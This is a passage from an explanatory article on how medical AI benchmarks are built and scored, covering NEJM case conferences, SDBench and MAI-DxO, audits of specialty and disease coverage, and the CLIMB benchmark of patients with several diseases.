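DiagnosisArena, also from 2025, has fewer cases, from more selective journals, across 28 specialties. Its builders used AI systems and human experts to screen the cases, and checked them for leaked answers. OpenAI's o1 got about 31 percent of them right. On MedR-Bench, models from roughly the same period generally scored above 85 percent on diagnosis when they had enough test results. Both scores are out of date, but the gap between them shows that tests built from real case reports can differ widely in difficulty.

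### The Boston case conferences

The cases researchers have used most to test diagnosis come from the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) has published since 1923. At these conferences, an expert reasons through a difficult case in front of colleagues before the confirmed diagnosis is revealed. Researchers have tested diagnostic programs on these cases for about half a century. In 2023, as Perets and colleagues recount, GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 39 percent of 70 such cases.

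Buckley and colleagues built CPC-Bench from 7,102 conferences and the journal's picture quizzes. It has 47,648 questions in ten tasks, including diagnosing from the opening presentation, planning tests, reading images and finding the study behind a medical claim. Ten physicians annotated cases, marking where new information arrived.

Those marks made it possible to show a model a case in stages. In 377 cases with about eight stages each, OpenAI's o3 had the correct diagnosis on its list 27 percent of the time after the first stage, and GPT-4o had it 24 percent of the time. By the fifth stage, o3's accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 15. Much of a model's score after reading a whole case therefore depends on questions and tests that the patient's doctors chose.

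The same team built Dr. CaBot, named after Richard Cabot, the doctor who started the conferences. It gives a language model two similar past cases as examples and lets it search 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers up to 25 times before it writes its argument. On the text tasks it scored 81 percent, against 76 percent for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet. Those three models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones. The percentages pool several tasks, including the literature search, so they aren't rates of correct diagnosis.

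Buckley and colleagues also had five internists compare CaBot's written reasoning with the original human expert's, without telling them which was which. The internists identified the source correctly in 16 of 62 trials, far fewer than expected from guessing, and rated CaBot's texts higher for quality.

A smaller experiment with CaBot comes closer to removing hindsight, because it used referral letters that doctors wrote before they knew the diagnosis. The 72 letters were sent to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research program for patients whose doctors haven't been able to explain their illness. CaBot put the correct diagnosis first in 35 cases, or 49 percent. For 46 of the patients, nobody had confirmed a diagnosis, so the network's leading hypothesis was counted as correct. Some letters evidently mentioned the eventual diagnosis, perhaps as a suspicion. In a subset of 26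 that didn't, CaBot put it first in 6, or 23 percent. Many doctors had already failed to diagnose these patients, so the low figure reflects the difficulty of the cases as well as the lack of hindsight, and 26 letters are too few to separate the two.

### A benchmark in which the model has to ask

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues, all at Microsoft, turned 304 consecutive NEJM conference cases into a benchmark called SDBench. They tried to keep models from benefiting from other doctors' choices of what to ask and test, so they hid nearly all of each case at the start. The model first sees two or three sentences describing, for example, a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever, trouble getting oxygen into his blood, and shadows on his lung scans. It can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

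Another language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the tested model requests it. It gives no hints or interpretations and rejects vague orders, so it returns a result for "complete blood count" but not for "blood work". Its role is similar to a simulated patient's, but it replies in clinical language, more like a medical record.

In early trials, people and models often asked for information the published case didn't include. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available", but players could tell from this that the question wasn't leading toward the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

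The invented results prevent accidental hints, but they probably make the cases cleaner than real ones. If the tested model ordered a brain scan for Mrs. Ames, the gatekeeper would supply a result that fits psittacosis. A real scan of an 82-year-old often shows small old strokes, which could mislead a doctor for a day.

A judge model compares the final answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that treatment would stay largely the same. Nori and colleagues also had physicians grade 112 answers. The physicians disagreed with the judge on five, usually because the judge was too strict. An answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one gets a 3. For a patient like Mrs. Ames, if the published diagnosis were psittacosis alone, an answer that also included her worsening heart failure could be marked wrong.

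SDBench also adds up the cost of reaching each diagnosis. Without this measure, the safest strategy would be to order every test. Each uninterrupted run of questions counts as one doctor's visit and costs 300 dollars, and ordering a test ends the visit. Software matches each test to a billing code and looks up its price in the 2023 price list of a large American health system. Suppose the model asks Mrs. Ames about her symptoms, orders a chest X-ray and a blood count, asks about pets, orders a psittacosis test and then answers. The total is 600 dollars for two visits, plus the price of the three tests.

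Nori and colleagues also built a system to take the test, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses up to three tests per round, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth tracks the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work for mistakes. After each debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives a final diagnosis.

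In the preprint, o3 alone solved 78.6 percent of the cases at an average of $7,850 each. With the five-doctor panel added, it solved 79.9 percent at $2,397, or 85.5 percent at $7,184 in its most accurate setting. So most of the diagnostic ability came from the underlying model. The panel's main contribution was to reach about the same accuracy for less than a third of the cost, though its most accurate setting added about seven points.

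### What the doctors were up against

Nori and colleagues also gave the cases to physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians solved 20 percent of the cases at an average cost of 2,963 dollars. Headlines that the system is four times as accurate as doctors come from this comparison.

These 21 physicians were all generalists. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reported that they couldn't use search engines, textbooks or AI, consult colleagues, or refer the patient to a specialist. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that such resources define modern medical practice and that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. The gap is so large that the small sample casts little doubt on whether it exists, but it leaves more doubt about how large the gap would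 be with other doctors.

The peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, answers part of the objection. In this version, physicians took the test both with and without textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The *Science* version also adds a set of more typical emergency department cases.

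| | 2025 preprint | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, NEJM cases | 85.5% | 83% |
| MAI-DxO, cheaper setting, NEJM cases | 79.9% | 81% |
| Physicians without references, NEJM cases | 20% | 22% |
| Physicians with references, NEJM cases | not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | not tested | 80% |
| Physicians, emergency cases | not tested | 47% |

The published figures are the ones to use. Access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so the original restriction exaggerated the gap. A fair description is now "more than twice as accurate", as in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A 47-point gap remained, so the lack of references can't explain most of the original gap.

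The absence of specialists might explain more. One of the 304 diagnoses is a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a hormonally active tumor. A generalist isn't expected to diagnose that alone. A good one would recognize that the baby is seriously ill and refer it to specialists who have seen the condition before, but SDBench gives no credit for that. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not specialist teams.

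The benchmark also has no healthy patients. Everyone in the NEJM set had a disease that doctors eventually identified, and "nothing serious, come back if it gets worse" is never the right answer, although it is often right in general practice. Common diseases do turn up, Covid-19 pneumonia among them, but only in cases that a teaching hospital found worth an hour of its experts' time. A system that suspected a rare disease in everybody would pay for it in test costs and hardly at all in accuracy. (This is an extreme case of spectrum bias.)

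### The case for hard cases

Researchers still have good reasons to use these cases. They are hard enough to distinguish between strong models, which the exam sets no longer do. The diagnosis usually rests on a biopsy, a laboratory result or the later course of the illness, so the answer key is more reliable than a hurried entry in a hospital record. The newest cases are also published after many models have finished training. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 latest cases as a hidden test for this reason, and Buckley and colleagues found similar scores on newer and older conferences, which suggests that memorization contributed little to the scores.

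Many common complaints, such as tension headaches or a stomach upset that passes in two days, never get a confirmed diagnosis. A benchmark that requires one to make its answer key reliable therefore leaves those patients out.

A high score on difficult published cases doesn't guarantee a higher score on ordinary ones. MAI-DxO solved 83 percent of the NEJM cases and 80 percent of the emergency cases, although physicians found the emergency cases much easier, solving 47 percent of them against 22 or 36 percent of the NEJM cases. At least on these figures, the cases that doctors find hard aren't the same as the cases that models find hard. Part of the reason may lie in the answer key. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain on the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, that the emergency cases come from de-identified hospital records. Nobody had polished those records for publication, so some of the system's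 misses could be due to errors or omissions in the notes.

The NEJM set is also small. Even with all 304 cases scored, a result of 83 percent would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and the published scores cover fewer cases because they leave out those set aside for development. The differences between 81, 83 and 85.5 percent could all be due to chance.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients will talk to the system, without anyone picking out the relevant facts for it beforehand. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently.

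## Which specialties and diseases do the benchmarks cover?

Medical benchmarks as a whole have no blueprint that fixes the share of each topic, as a licensing exam does, so the mix depends on what hundreds of research teams have chosen to build. Several groups have measured this mix, but each counted a different unit (benchmarks, mentions of a disease, cases or studies), so their counts can't simply be added up.

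### An audit of 56 benchmarks

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited 56 medical benchmarks published between 2018 and 2025. They scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on each of the 46 criteria in MedCheck, a checklist they wrote themselves. GPT-4o, with web search, proposed the scores, and one of three language-processing researchers then checked each benchmark's scores against its paper, code and website.

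Chen and colleagues sorted the 56 benchmarks by the chapters of ICD-11, the current edition of the International Classification of Diseases. Diseases of the muscles, bones and joints appear in 16 benchmarks, skin diseases in 15, respiratory diseases in 14 and cancers in 13. Mental disorders and diseases of the blood and immune system are among the least covered. Chen and colleagues also counted the benchmarks by hospital department, using an official Chinese list. Surgery appears in 12 benchmarks, general practice in 11 and medical imaging in 9, while rehabilitation, occupational health and child health care are among the least represented.

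Many of the 56 benchmarks are based on images. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, EndoBench covers endoscopy, and PathVQA asks questions about pathology images. Chen and colleagues say that joint, skin, lung and cancer benchmarks are the most common because those fields have many public images. The figure of 16 therefore doesn't show how many benchmarks contain written cases of joint disease.

The counts probably also miss a lot of coverage. Two ICD-11 chapters, on conditions that begin around birth and on developmental anomalies, had no benchmark at all. That seems unlikely, because the group includes MedQA and MedMCQA, two exam sets with plenty of pediatrics. The chapters probably came up empty because the researchers relied on what each benchmark's builders had published about it. In their worked example of an audit, a benchmark recognizable as MedQA from its 61,097 questions gets 0 points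 for diversity because its builders didn't describe which specialties it covers. So a low count can mean that few benchmarks include a field, or that few builders mentioned it.

### What 21.8 percent coverage means

Chen and colleagues also gave each benchmark a coverage ratio:

coverage = (disease chapters included + departments included) / (all disease chapters + all departments)

The coverage score uses 23 disease chapters and an unstated number of departments. If there are 27 departments, making 50 categories in total, a benchmark with cases from eight chapters and three departments scores (8 + 3)/(23 + 27), or 22 percent. The average over the 56 benchmarks was 21.8 percent, so on this assumption a typical benchmark includes cases from about 11 of the 50 categories.

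A category counts as covered if the benchmark has even one case from it. A benchmark with 993 heart cases and one case from each of seven other chapters would cover the same eight chapters as a benchmark with 125 cases from each. Mrs. Ames's pneumonia falls into the respiratory chapter, but a benchmark could count as covering that chapter if its only respiratory case were a teenager's asthma attack.

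The average also doesn't show whether the benchmarks overlap. If each covered a fifth of medicine, the average would be the same whether all 56 covered the same fifth or together covered the whole field. It's also reasonable for an endoscopy benchmark to leave out psychiatry.

Another weakness of the scoring rule is that it grades benchmarks relative to each other. A benchmark gets 2 points for diversity if its coverage is above the average of 21.8 percent and 1 point if it is below. If every benchmark doubled its coverage and Chen and colleagues recalculated the average, the same ones would still get 1 point.

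In the main text of the paper, 37 of the 56 benchmarks (66 percent) are insufficiently diverse or representative. The appendix gives "39% (21 out of 56)" for benchmarks that lack a clear definition or discussion of diversity, although 21 out of 56 is 37.5 percent. The 37 probably includes every benchmark that missed full marks and the 21 only those with 0 points, but the paper doesn't explain this. The share of benchmarks that measure only one thing, such as accuracy, also differs, at 34 percent in the main text and 39 percent in the appendix.

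The audit may also be too lenient. MedQA gets full marks for representativeness because its paper reports the lengths and types of its questions. Those statistics don't describe patients, and MedCheck's own rule for full marks requires a comparison with the target population. The 37 is best read as a rough sign that most benchmarks fall short on diversity or representativeness, and it may well be too low.

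### What people ask about in HealthBench

Counting the contents of a single benchmark avoids some of these problems. In *Dissecting HealthBench*, Liu and Liu (2025) ran medical text-analysis software over all 5,000 HealthBench conversations and checked 100 of them by hand. They found 26 specialties and every relevant chapter of ICD-10, the older edition of the classification. Fewer than half of the conversations (2,270) name a disease. Together, these mention 674 different diseases 3,837 times.

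Hypersensitivity (allergic reactions) is mentioned most often, 162 times, followed by dehydration (104) and diabetes (94). Postpartum depression and pregnancy have 74 mentions each, stroke has 69 and high blood pressure has 68. The 57 rare diseases together have 176. A quarter of the conversations (25.2 percent) involve more than one specialty, but the patients in them don't necessarily have several diseases. For example, a question about migraine medicine during pregnancy involves both neurology and obstetrics, but the woman asking may be otherwise healthy.

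Liu and Liu call this mix "query-driven" because it reflects what people ask chatbots about rather than how common each disease is. They consider this a strength in a test of chatbots for patients. The argument is reasonable, since a parent whose child breaks out in hives may be more likely to ask a chatbot about it than someone whose blood pressure has been under control for years.

The evidence for the claim is weaker because most HealthBench conversations are synthetic, as Liu and Liu acknowledge, and they didn't compare the mix with a log of real questions. They measured something closer to what the benchmark's makers expected people to ask. For instance, postpartum depression has more mentions than anxiety (61), which may reflect a list of scenarios someone wrote.

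Only 1,030 of the conversations give the patient's age. Of those, 368 are about children and 147 are about people over 65, so only 3 percent of the benchmark is known to be about older people. Some of the conversations that don't give an age may also be about older people, since parents usually mention a child's age and adults often leave out their own. But if the age isn't in the conversation and the grading criteria don't depend on it, a model can give an 82-year-old advice suited to a 40-year-old without losing points.

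### One case per disease

Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, pooled cases from five public sources into a diagnosis benchmark called MeDxBench. It has 4,421 cases: 1,489 from MedQA, 988 from case reports in PubMed (an index of medical papers), 897 from DiagnosisArena, 847 from MedMCQA and 200 from CRAFT-MD, a set of vignettes. They kept only items that called for a diagnosis and had a description longer than 200 characters, and removed duplicates and items that needed an image. Fewer than half a percent of MedMCQA's questions, most of which are very short, met these criteria.

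The cases fall into 20 specialties, and the largest are infectious diseases (11.1 percent), neurology (9.7 percent) and emergency medicine (8.9 percent). These shares reflect the specialty mix of the five sources. Pediatrics is the most common specialty in both exam sets, dermatology in DiagnosisArena and CRAFT-MD, and infectious diseases in the PubMed reports.

The 4,421 cases have 4,113 different diagnoses, so most diseases appear about once. Sanghvi and colleagues class 655 of the diagnoses as common (more than 1 person in 100 worldwide), 1,098 as uncommon and 2,360 as rare (fewer than 1 in 2,000). Some of the labels may be the same disease under two names, but most diseases still have only one or two cases. That is too few to test how well a model handles the different ways a disease can present, such as a urinary infection in a young woman and in a man of 90.

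A benchmark's share of rare diseases affects the overall score. Sanghvi and colleagues had models question a simulated patient before giving a diagnosis. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right in 56 percent of cases with a common disease, 55 percent with an uncommon one and 37 percent with a rare one. Their own system, which adds several helper programs to the same model, scored 61, 65 and 49 percent respectively. Neither setup did clearly better on common diseases than on uncommon ones, possibly because doctors usually write up a common disease only when the case is unusual.

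### Counting studies

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of 247 studies that tested language models on medical tasks. The literature search dates from January 2025, so the count is nearly two years old. GPT-5 mini assigned each study to one or more of 19 specialties, and no human checked a sample of its work. Internal medicine has 57 studies, surgery 40, radiology 35 and ophthalmology 24. Psychiatry has 7, dermatology 6, and rehabilitation and general practice 3 each.

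General practice ranks second among the departments in the MedCheck audit but last here. This may be because a broad benchmark of everyday questions is easy to label as general practice, whereas studies often come from specialists who test a model on their own field. Skin diseases show a similar gap, with 15 benchmarks in one count and 6 studies in the other, probably because image sets make up much of the first count.

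The specialty labels are also a problem. Mrs. Ames's case could fall under emergency medicine, internal medicine or infectious diseases, depending on who labels it. It couldn't fall under geriatrics, because that isn't one of the 19 specialties.

Some of the same fields are also common in published case reports. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) collected 53,617 reports from 12 disciplines and found them heavily concentrated in internal medicine and surgery.

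| Material | Unit | Most frequent | Scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 benchmarks in the MedCheck audit | Benchmarks | Joints and muscles 16, skin 15, lungs 14, cancers 13; surgery 12, general practice 11, imaging 9 | Mental, blood and immune disorders; rehabilitation, occupational health, child health care |
| HealthBench | 3,837 mentions of a disease | Allergic reactions 162, dehydration 104, diabetes 94 | Rare diseases, 176 together |
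| MeDxBench | 4,421 cases | Infectious diseases 11.1%, neurology 9.7%, emergency medicine 8.9% | Common diseases, 655 of 4,113 diagnoses |
| Safety review | 247 studies | Internal medicine 57, surgery 40, radiology 35 | Laboratory medicine 4, rehabilitation 3, general practice 3 |

### Benchmark questions against visits to the doctor

None of these counts shows how far the benchmarks' mix is from that of real patients. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for six benchmarks of questions from the public: HealthBench, two sets of short web questions, a set of posts from a medical forum, and two sets of prompts built from wearable devices' sleep and fitness data. Removing questions that seemed to come from health professionals left 18,707. GPT-5.2 sorted these by purpose, and two doctors who reviewed a sample of 80 found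 97 percent of its labels reasonable.

The real mix comes from a national survey of visits to doctors' offices, published in 2021 by the US National Center for Health Statistics. The middle column below shows the shares recalculated without the 3,271 wearable prompts, which are all requests for general advice and so lower every other category's share.

| Purpose | All six benchmarks | Without the wearable prompts | Visits to US doctors' offices |
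|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term condition | 5.5% | 6.7% | 39% |
| New problem | 24.2% | 29.3% | 24% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 3.3% | 23% |

Long-term conditions make up 39 percent of the visits but at most 7 percent of the questions. Diabetes and high blood pressure, both common in family practice, together account for 383 of the 18,707 questions. New problems make up nearly the same share of visits and questions, but this is partly luck, since the match disappears when the wearable prompts are left out.

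The survey doesn't settle what a benchmark should contain, because it leaves out emergency departments and hospital wards, and people may ask a chatbot about things they wouldn't take to a doctor. Rajkomar and colleagues call the comparison approximate for this reason. Diagnostic benchmarks can also reasonably leave out check-ups and repeat prescriptions, since those visits rarely involve a new diagnosis. But even a perfect score on such a benchmark would mainly concern the quarter of office visits that are about a new problem. Many patients with new problems also have long-term conditions, as Mrs. Ames has diabetes and heart failure.

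Older patients are also underrepresented. Americans aged 65 and over make 550 office visits a year per 100 people, compared with 173 for those aged 18 to 44, but only 4.6 percent of the benchmark questions are recognizably about someone over 65. The true share is probably higher, because questions that give no sign of age are counted in the adult group.

### Why some fields are thin

Chen and colleagues attribute the gaps to the kind of data each field produces. An X-ray or a photograph of a rash is a single file that a hospital can strip of names, label and publish. Exam questions are already written. Psychiatric diagnosis depends on interviews, rating scales and a person's life history, which are much harder to collect and standardize.

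This explanation fits the sets that doctors and researchers make, but patients readily write about their mental health. Rajkomar and colleagues found 685 questions that mention anxiety and 377 that mention depression, most of them in the forum posts. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which draws on online medical communities, has 205 psychiatric cases out of 2,756, the third-highest count among its 38 specialties. So psychiatry is underrepresented partly because of where benchmark builders get their material.

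Even so, the most dangerous situations are rare. Of the 18,707 questions, 73 involve suicidal thoughts, and 62 of those are forum posts. Only 9 come from the HealthBench and wearable sets, although a chatbot would encounter a person in crisis in a conversation.

A benchmark dedicated to one specialty can fill the gap in coverage but still have an unrealistic mix of cases. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) takes its cases from psychiatry textbooks, which favor rare, complex or "classic" patients. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark's proportions of disorders don't match the population's, and that it underrepresents severe psychosis and other emergencies.

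Rehabilitation is hard to benchmark because it seldom ends in a diagnosis. An X-ray and blood tests can confirm Mrs. Ames's pneumonia within a day or two. Whether she will be able to climb her own stairs again depends on weeks of exercise, her heart and who is at home to help, so there is no single correct answer to put in a scoring key. In occupational health, the diagnosis can be definite, but it may depend on what someone breathed in at work 20 years ago, and a short vignette that mentions this gives the answer away.

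### Language and country

English appears in 45 of the 56 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues audited and Chinese in 17. Other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Portuguese, appear in two to six each. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project to evaluate medical AI, published a review of 388 candidate benchmarks in November 2026. English was similarly common there, appearing in 88 percent. The project picked five benchmarks for its own ranking, with 1,034 tasks. Its reviewers could identify the country for 338 of the tasks, and it was the United States for 318 of them.

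The likely right answer depends on the country. A child with a fever needs a malaria test in rural Nigeria but almost certainly not in Ohio. Malaria and tuberculosis together kill more than 1.8 million people a year, but Rajkomar and colleagues found only 39 questions about malaria and 25 about tuberculosis, compared with 365 about Covid-19.

### Scores by specialty in 2026

Thin coverage of some specialties would matter less if models did equally well in all of them. *InclusionMed* breaks down scores by specialty for the ten models ranked highest in its overall index. The scores come from HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 questions from clinicians that is separate from the 5,000 conversations. They run from 0 to 100 and are adjusted for answer length.

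| Specialty | Median of ten models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 60.6 | 43.3 | 74.0 |
| Internal medicine | 58.2 | 41.4 | 65.0 |
| General practice | 53.5 | 34.6 | 68.5 |
| Surgery | 51.5 | 36.0 | 59.0 |
| Pediatrics | 49.9 | 36.8 | 56.5 |
| Psychiatry | 49.4 | 23.0 | 70.2 |

Psychiatry has the lowest median score and by far the widest range. GPT-6 Astra scored 70.2, its second-best result in any specialty, so the questions are evidently answerable, but three of the ten models scored 30 or less. A hospital choosing a model for psychiatric work would learn little from an average over all specialties.

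Pediatrics looks like a more general weakness. No model scored above 57 on it, and it was the worst specialty for four of the five top-ranked models: Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The median scores for pediatrics and psychiatry differ by half a point, which is too little to be meaningful with 525 questions spread over all the specialties.

These questions also cover treatment, paperwork and teaching, so the scores aren't rates of correct diagnosis. For diagnosis alone, Sanghvi and colleagues give results by specialty on MeDxBench, though with GPT-4o. Their system did best in endocrinology (69 percent), orthopedics (68 percent) and obstetrics and gynecology (65 percent). It improved on the plain model in every specialty except emergency medicine, where it often wrongly diagnosed neurological or lung disease. In rheumatology, its wrong diagnoses were spread across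 several other specialties. Autoimmune diseases often show up first in the heart, nerves or kidneys, and the system tended to name a disease of that organ and miss the underlying autoimmune disease.

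## Do benchmarks test patients with several conditions at once?

Mrs. Ames, who has diabetes and heart failure, is fairly typical for her age. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that multimorbidity affects more than half of people aged 65 and over, citing a 2012 study in *The Lancet* by Barnett and colleagues. *Uncovering Multimorbidity Patterns Through a Novel Randomized Clustering Algorithm* (Jafari and Balasubramanian, 2026) cites an estimate that 19 percent of US adults of all ages had four or more chronic conditions in 2014.

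Patients with several conditions rarely share the same combination of diseases. In a national US health survey covering 2016 to 2019, Jafari and Balasubramanian found 32,789 different combinations of two to seven conditions. Over 90 percent of the combinations of four or more occurred in only one participant each. Even a list of 49 diseases allows 1,176 pairs and 211,876 groups of four, so a benchmark can't cover combinations the way it covers diseases. It can only sample some of them and test whether a model can handle a mix it is unlikely to have seen before.

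### Mentioning a disease and testing for it

A benchmark item can include a second disease in three ways, which differ in how much they require of the model. The least demanding is to mention the disease as background, as the exam version of Mrs. Ames's case does with her diabetes and heart failure. A model could ignore both and still get full marks.

An item is more demanding if the answer depends on the other disease. If Mrs. Ames's blood glucose had been 38 mg/dL instead of 126, the right answer would have been low blood sugar, probably caused by her diabetes tablet, glipizide. The most demanding items require the model to name every condition causing the symptoms. If she had both pneumonia and worsening heart failure, answering only "pneumonia" would be incomplete.

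The best-known diagnostic sets, including MedQA, CUPCase and SDBench, mostly mention a patient's other illnesses and score only one answer. These patients may well have several diseases, but the score doesn't depend on whether the model detects them.

Some benchmarks exclude patients with several conditions. *MentalSeek-Dx* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from 712 real psychiatric records and left out everyone with more than one disorder "to ensure label clarity". It also left out records with ambiguous conclusions. These choices are understandable because a program can score a single label by checking whether two names match. But depression and anxiety often occur together, so excluding patients with more than one disorder removes one of the most common kinds of psychiatric patient. *PsychBench* (2025), which also uses clinical data, instead keeps to one answer by scoring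 the "principal diagnosis".

### How CLIMB builds its patients

CLIMB, which appeared in September 2026, requires models to list all of a patient's diseases. Kesmen and colleagues constructed its patients from two existing sources so that they could control how many diseases each one had.

DDXPlus contains about 1.3 million computer-generated patient records. Each has an age, a sex, symptoms, a medical history and exactly one of 49 diseases, all of which can cause a cough, a sore throat or trouble breathing. The records also include a differential diagnosis, but it lists other possible explanations, not other diseases the patient has. ePOCT+ is a decision algorithm for examining sick children under 15, which researchers tested in a trial in Tanzania. It is a branching series of questions, examinations and tests whose paths end in diagnoses.

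To make a patient with *k* diseases, the generator draws them one at a time. It picks the first according to how common each disease is. After that, it also takes into account which diseases tend to occur together:

p(d | R) ∝ P(d) × ∏ ℓ(d, d′), with the product running over every d′ in R

Here R is the set of diseases already drawn and P(d) is how common disease d is. The factor ℓ(d, d′) is P(d, d′) / (P(d) × P(d′)), or how many times as often d and d′ occur together as they would by chance. Suppose a patient already has disease A, and the candidates for the next draw include X, which 2 percent of patients have, and Y, which 10 percent have. If X occurs with A ten times as often as chance would predict, and Y occurs with A as often as chance would predict, their weights are 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and 0.10 × 1 = 0.1. The generator will pick X twice as often as Y, although Y is five times as common.

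For ePOCT+, Kesmen and colleagues calculated these factors from the diagnoses in 36,779 real records. DDXPlus has no patients with two diseases, so they had a language model estimate the factors instead. They also used a language model to flag pairs of diseases that can't coexist, and clinicians checked the flagged pairs. The mix of diseases in the DDXPlus half of CLIMB therefore depends partly on a language model's estimates of which diseases occur together.

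The generator then merges the findings. For DDXPlus, it takes one record per disease, from patients of the same sex and similar age. The merged patient has every symptom that appears in any of the records and gets the highest grade for symptoms rated on a scale, such as pain intensity. For ePOCT+, the generator follows one path to each diagnosis and combines the answers along the way. If two records or paths contradict each other, it tries again, if necessary with new diseases. Each disease must contribute at least one finding that none of the others does. Finally, the generator adds one or two unrelated complaints, as real patients also have these.

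This produced 800 patients from each source, 200 for each number of diseases from one to four. DDXPlus patients with one disease have a median of 15 findings, and those with four diseases have a median of 38.

Kesmen and colleagues tested six models on these patients in two ways. With full information, the model gets the opening complaint and every finding. In the interview, it gets only the opening complaint and can ask a simulated patient up to 20 questions, which are answered from the same record. Either way, the model chooses from a list of possible diseases. It is told that the patient may have more than one disease, but not how many.

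### Scoring a list of diseases

CLIMB uses two scores. The Jaccard score is the number of diseases that appear in both the true list and the model's list, divided by the number that appear in either. Exact-set recovery counts a case as correct only if the two lists are identical.

Suppose Mrs. Ames has pneumonia and worsening heart failure, and the model answers pneumonia and urinary infection. One disease is on both lists and three are on at least one, so the Jaccard score is 1/3. Exact-set recovery gives the answer zero. A rule that accepts any correct diagnosis, like the one in the viva voce benchmark, would give it full marks.

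| Model's answer (truth: A and B) | Jaccard | Exact set | Any correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### One disease, then two

Averaged over patients with one to four diseases, none of the six models recovered the exact set of diseases in more than 10 percent of the interviews. With full information, the best average was 26 percent, by Gemini-3.8-Flash on DDXPlus. Recovery fell steeply as the number of diseases rose. The table shows exact-set recovery on DDXPlus for Gemini-3.8-Flash, GPT-5.6 and a simple classifier that Kesmen and colleagues trained for comparison.

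| Diseases | Gemini, full record | Gemini, interview | GPT-5.6, full record | GPT-5.6, interview | Classifier, full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 22% | 30% | 27% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 23% | 8% | 10% | 6% | 91% |
| 3 | 4% | 1% | 4% | <1% | 79.5% |
| 4 | <1% | <1% | <1% | 0% | 79% |

Some decline is inevitable, because the model has to get both diseases right. If Gemini had diagnosed each disease as well in a pair as alone, it would have identified about 0.76 × 0.76, or 58 percent, of the pairs. It identified 23 percent, so one disease made the other harder to diagnose, or the combination led Gemini to add diseases that weren't there.

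The classifier settles whether the task is possible. It is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up the weight of each finding for and against a disease. It recovered between 79 and 99 percent of the sets from the same records, so the information was there. It isn't a fair rival to the language models, though, because it had trained on almost 80,000 patients from the same generator and had learned that generator's habits. (On ePOCT+ it was nearly perfect, which means less, since 43 percent of newly generated patients there are exact copies of test patients.)

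On patients with a single disease, GPT-5.6 scored 30 percent and Gemini 76. Much of the gap comes from naming diseases the patient didn't have. Across the six models, the average answer for a one-disease patient named about two diseases. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they mention that the patient may have more than one disease, and in the interview they also tell the model not to stop after finding one likely diagnosis. For patients with more diseases, omissions become the bigger problem. With full information, the models named 89 percent of the true diseases in patients with one disease and 55 percent in patients with four.

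### What a single-answer score would have shown

A benchmark that accepts any correct diagnosis gets easier as the number of diseases per patient rises. Suppose a model has an even chance of naming each of a patient's diseases, independently of the others. It names at least one correctly half the time when the patient has one disease, and about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴) when the patient has four. Its chance of naming all four is about 6 percent (0.5⁴), so its score would fall with each added disease if the benchmark required every diagnosis.

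In CLIMB's interviews, the models named at least one true disease more often as the number of diseases grew, but the share of lists that included every disease fell to nearly zero. Kesmen and colleagues also ran a version in which Gemma-4, a small open model from Google, had to give only the most likely diagnosis. It named a true one in 42 percent of patients with four diseases. In the ordinary interviews, it didn't find all four diseases in any of 200 patients.

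Even when the models were told how many diseases to look for, the rate at which they identified the exact set fell sharply. When they had full information but weren't told the number, they listed the right number of diseases for 14 percent of four-disease patients, and only 7 percent of those lists were correct.

### Where the second disease goes missing

A model can miss a disease by not asking the relevant question or by misinterpreting the answers. To distinguish these two causes, Kesmen and colleagues ran 336 consultations in which GPT-5.6 chose questions from a fixed list of 49 for patients with one or two of seven respiratory diseases. For comparison, they trained a decision tree on other patients from the same source. A decision tree is a simple program that selects whichever question best narrows down the possibilities.

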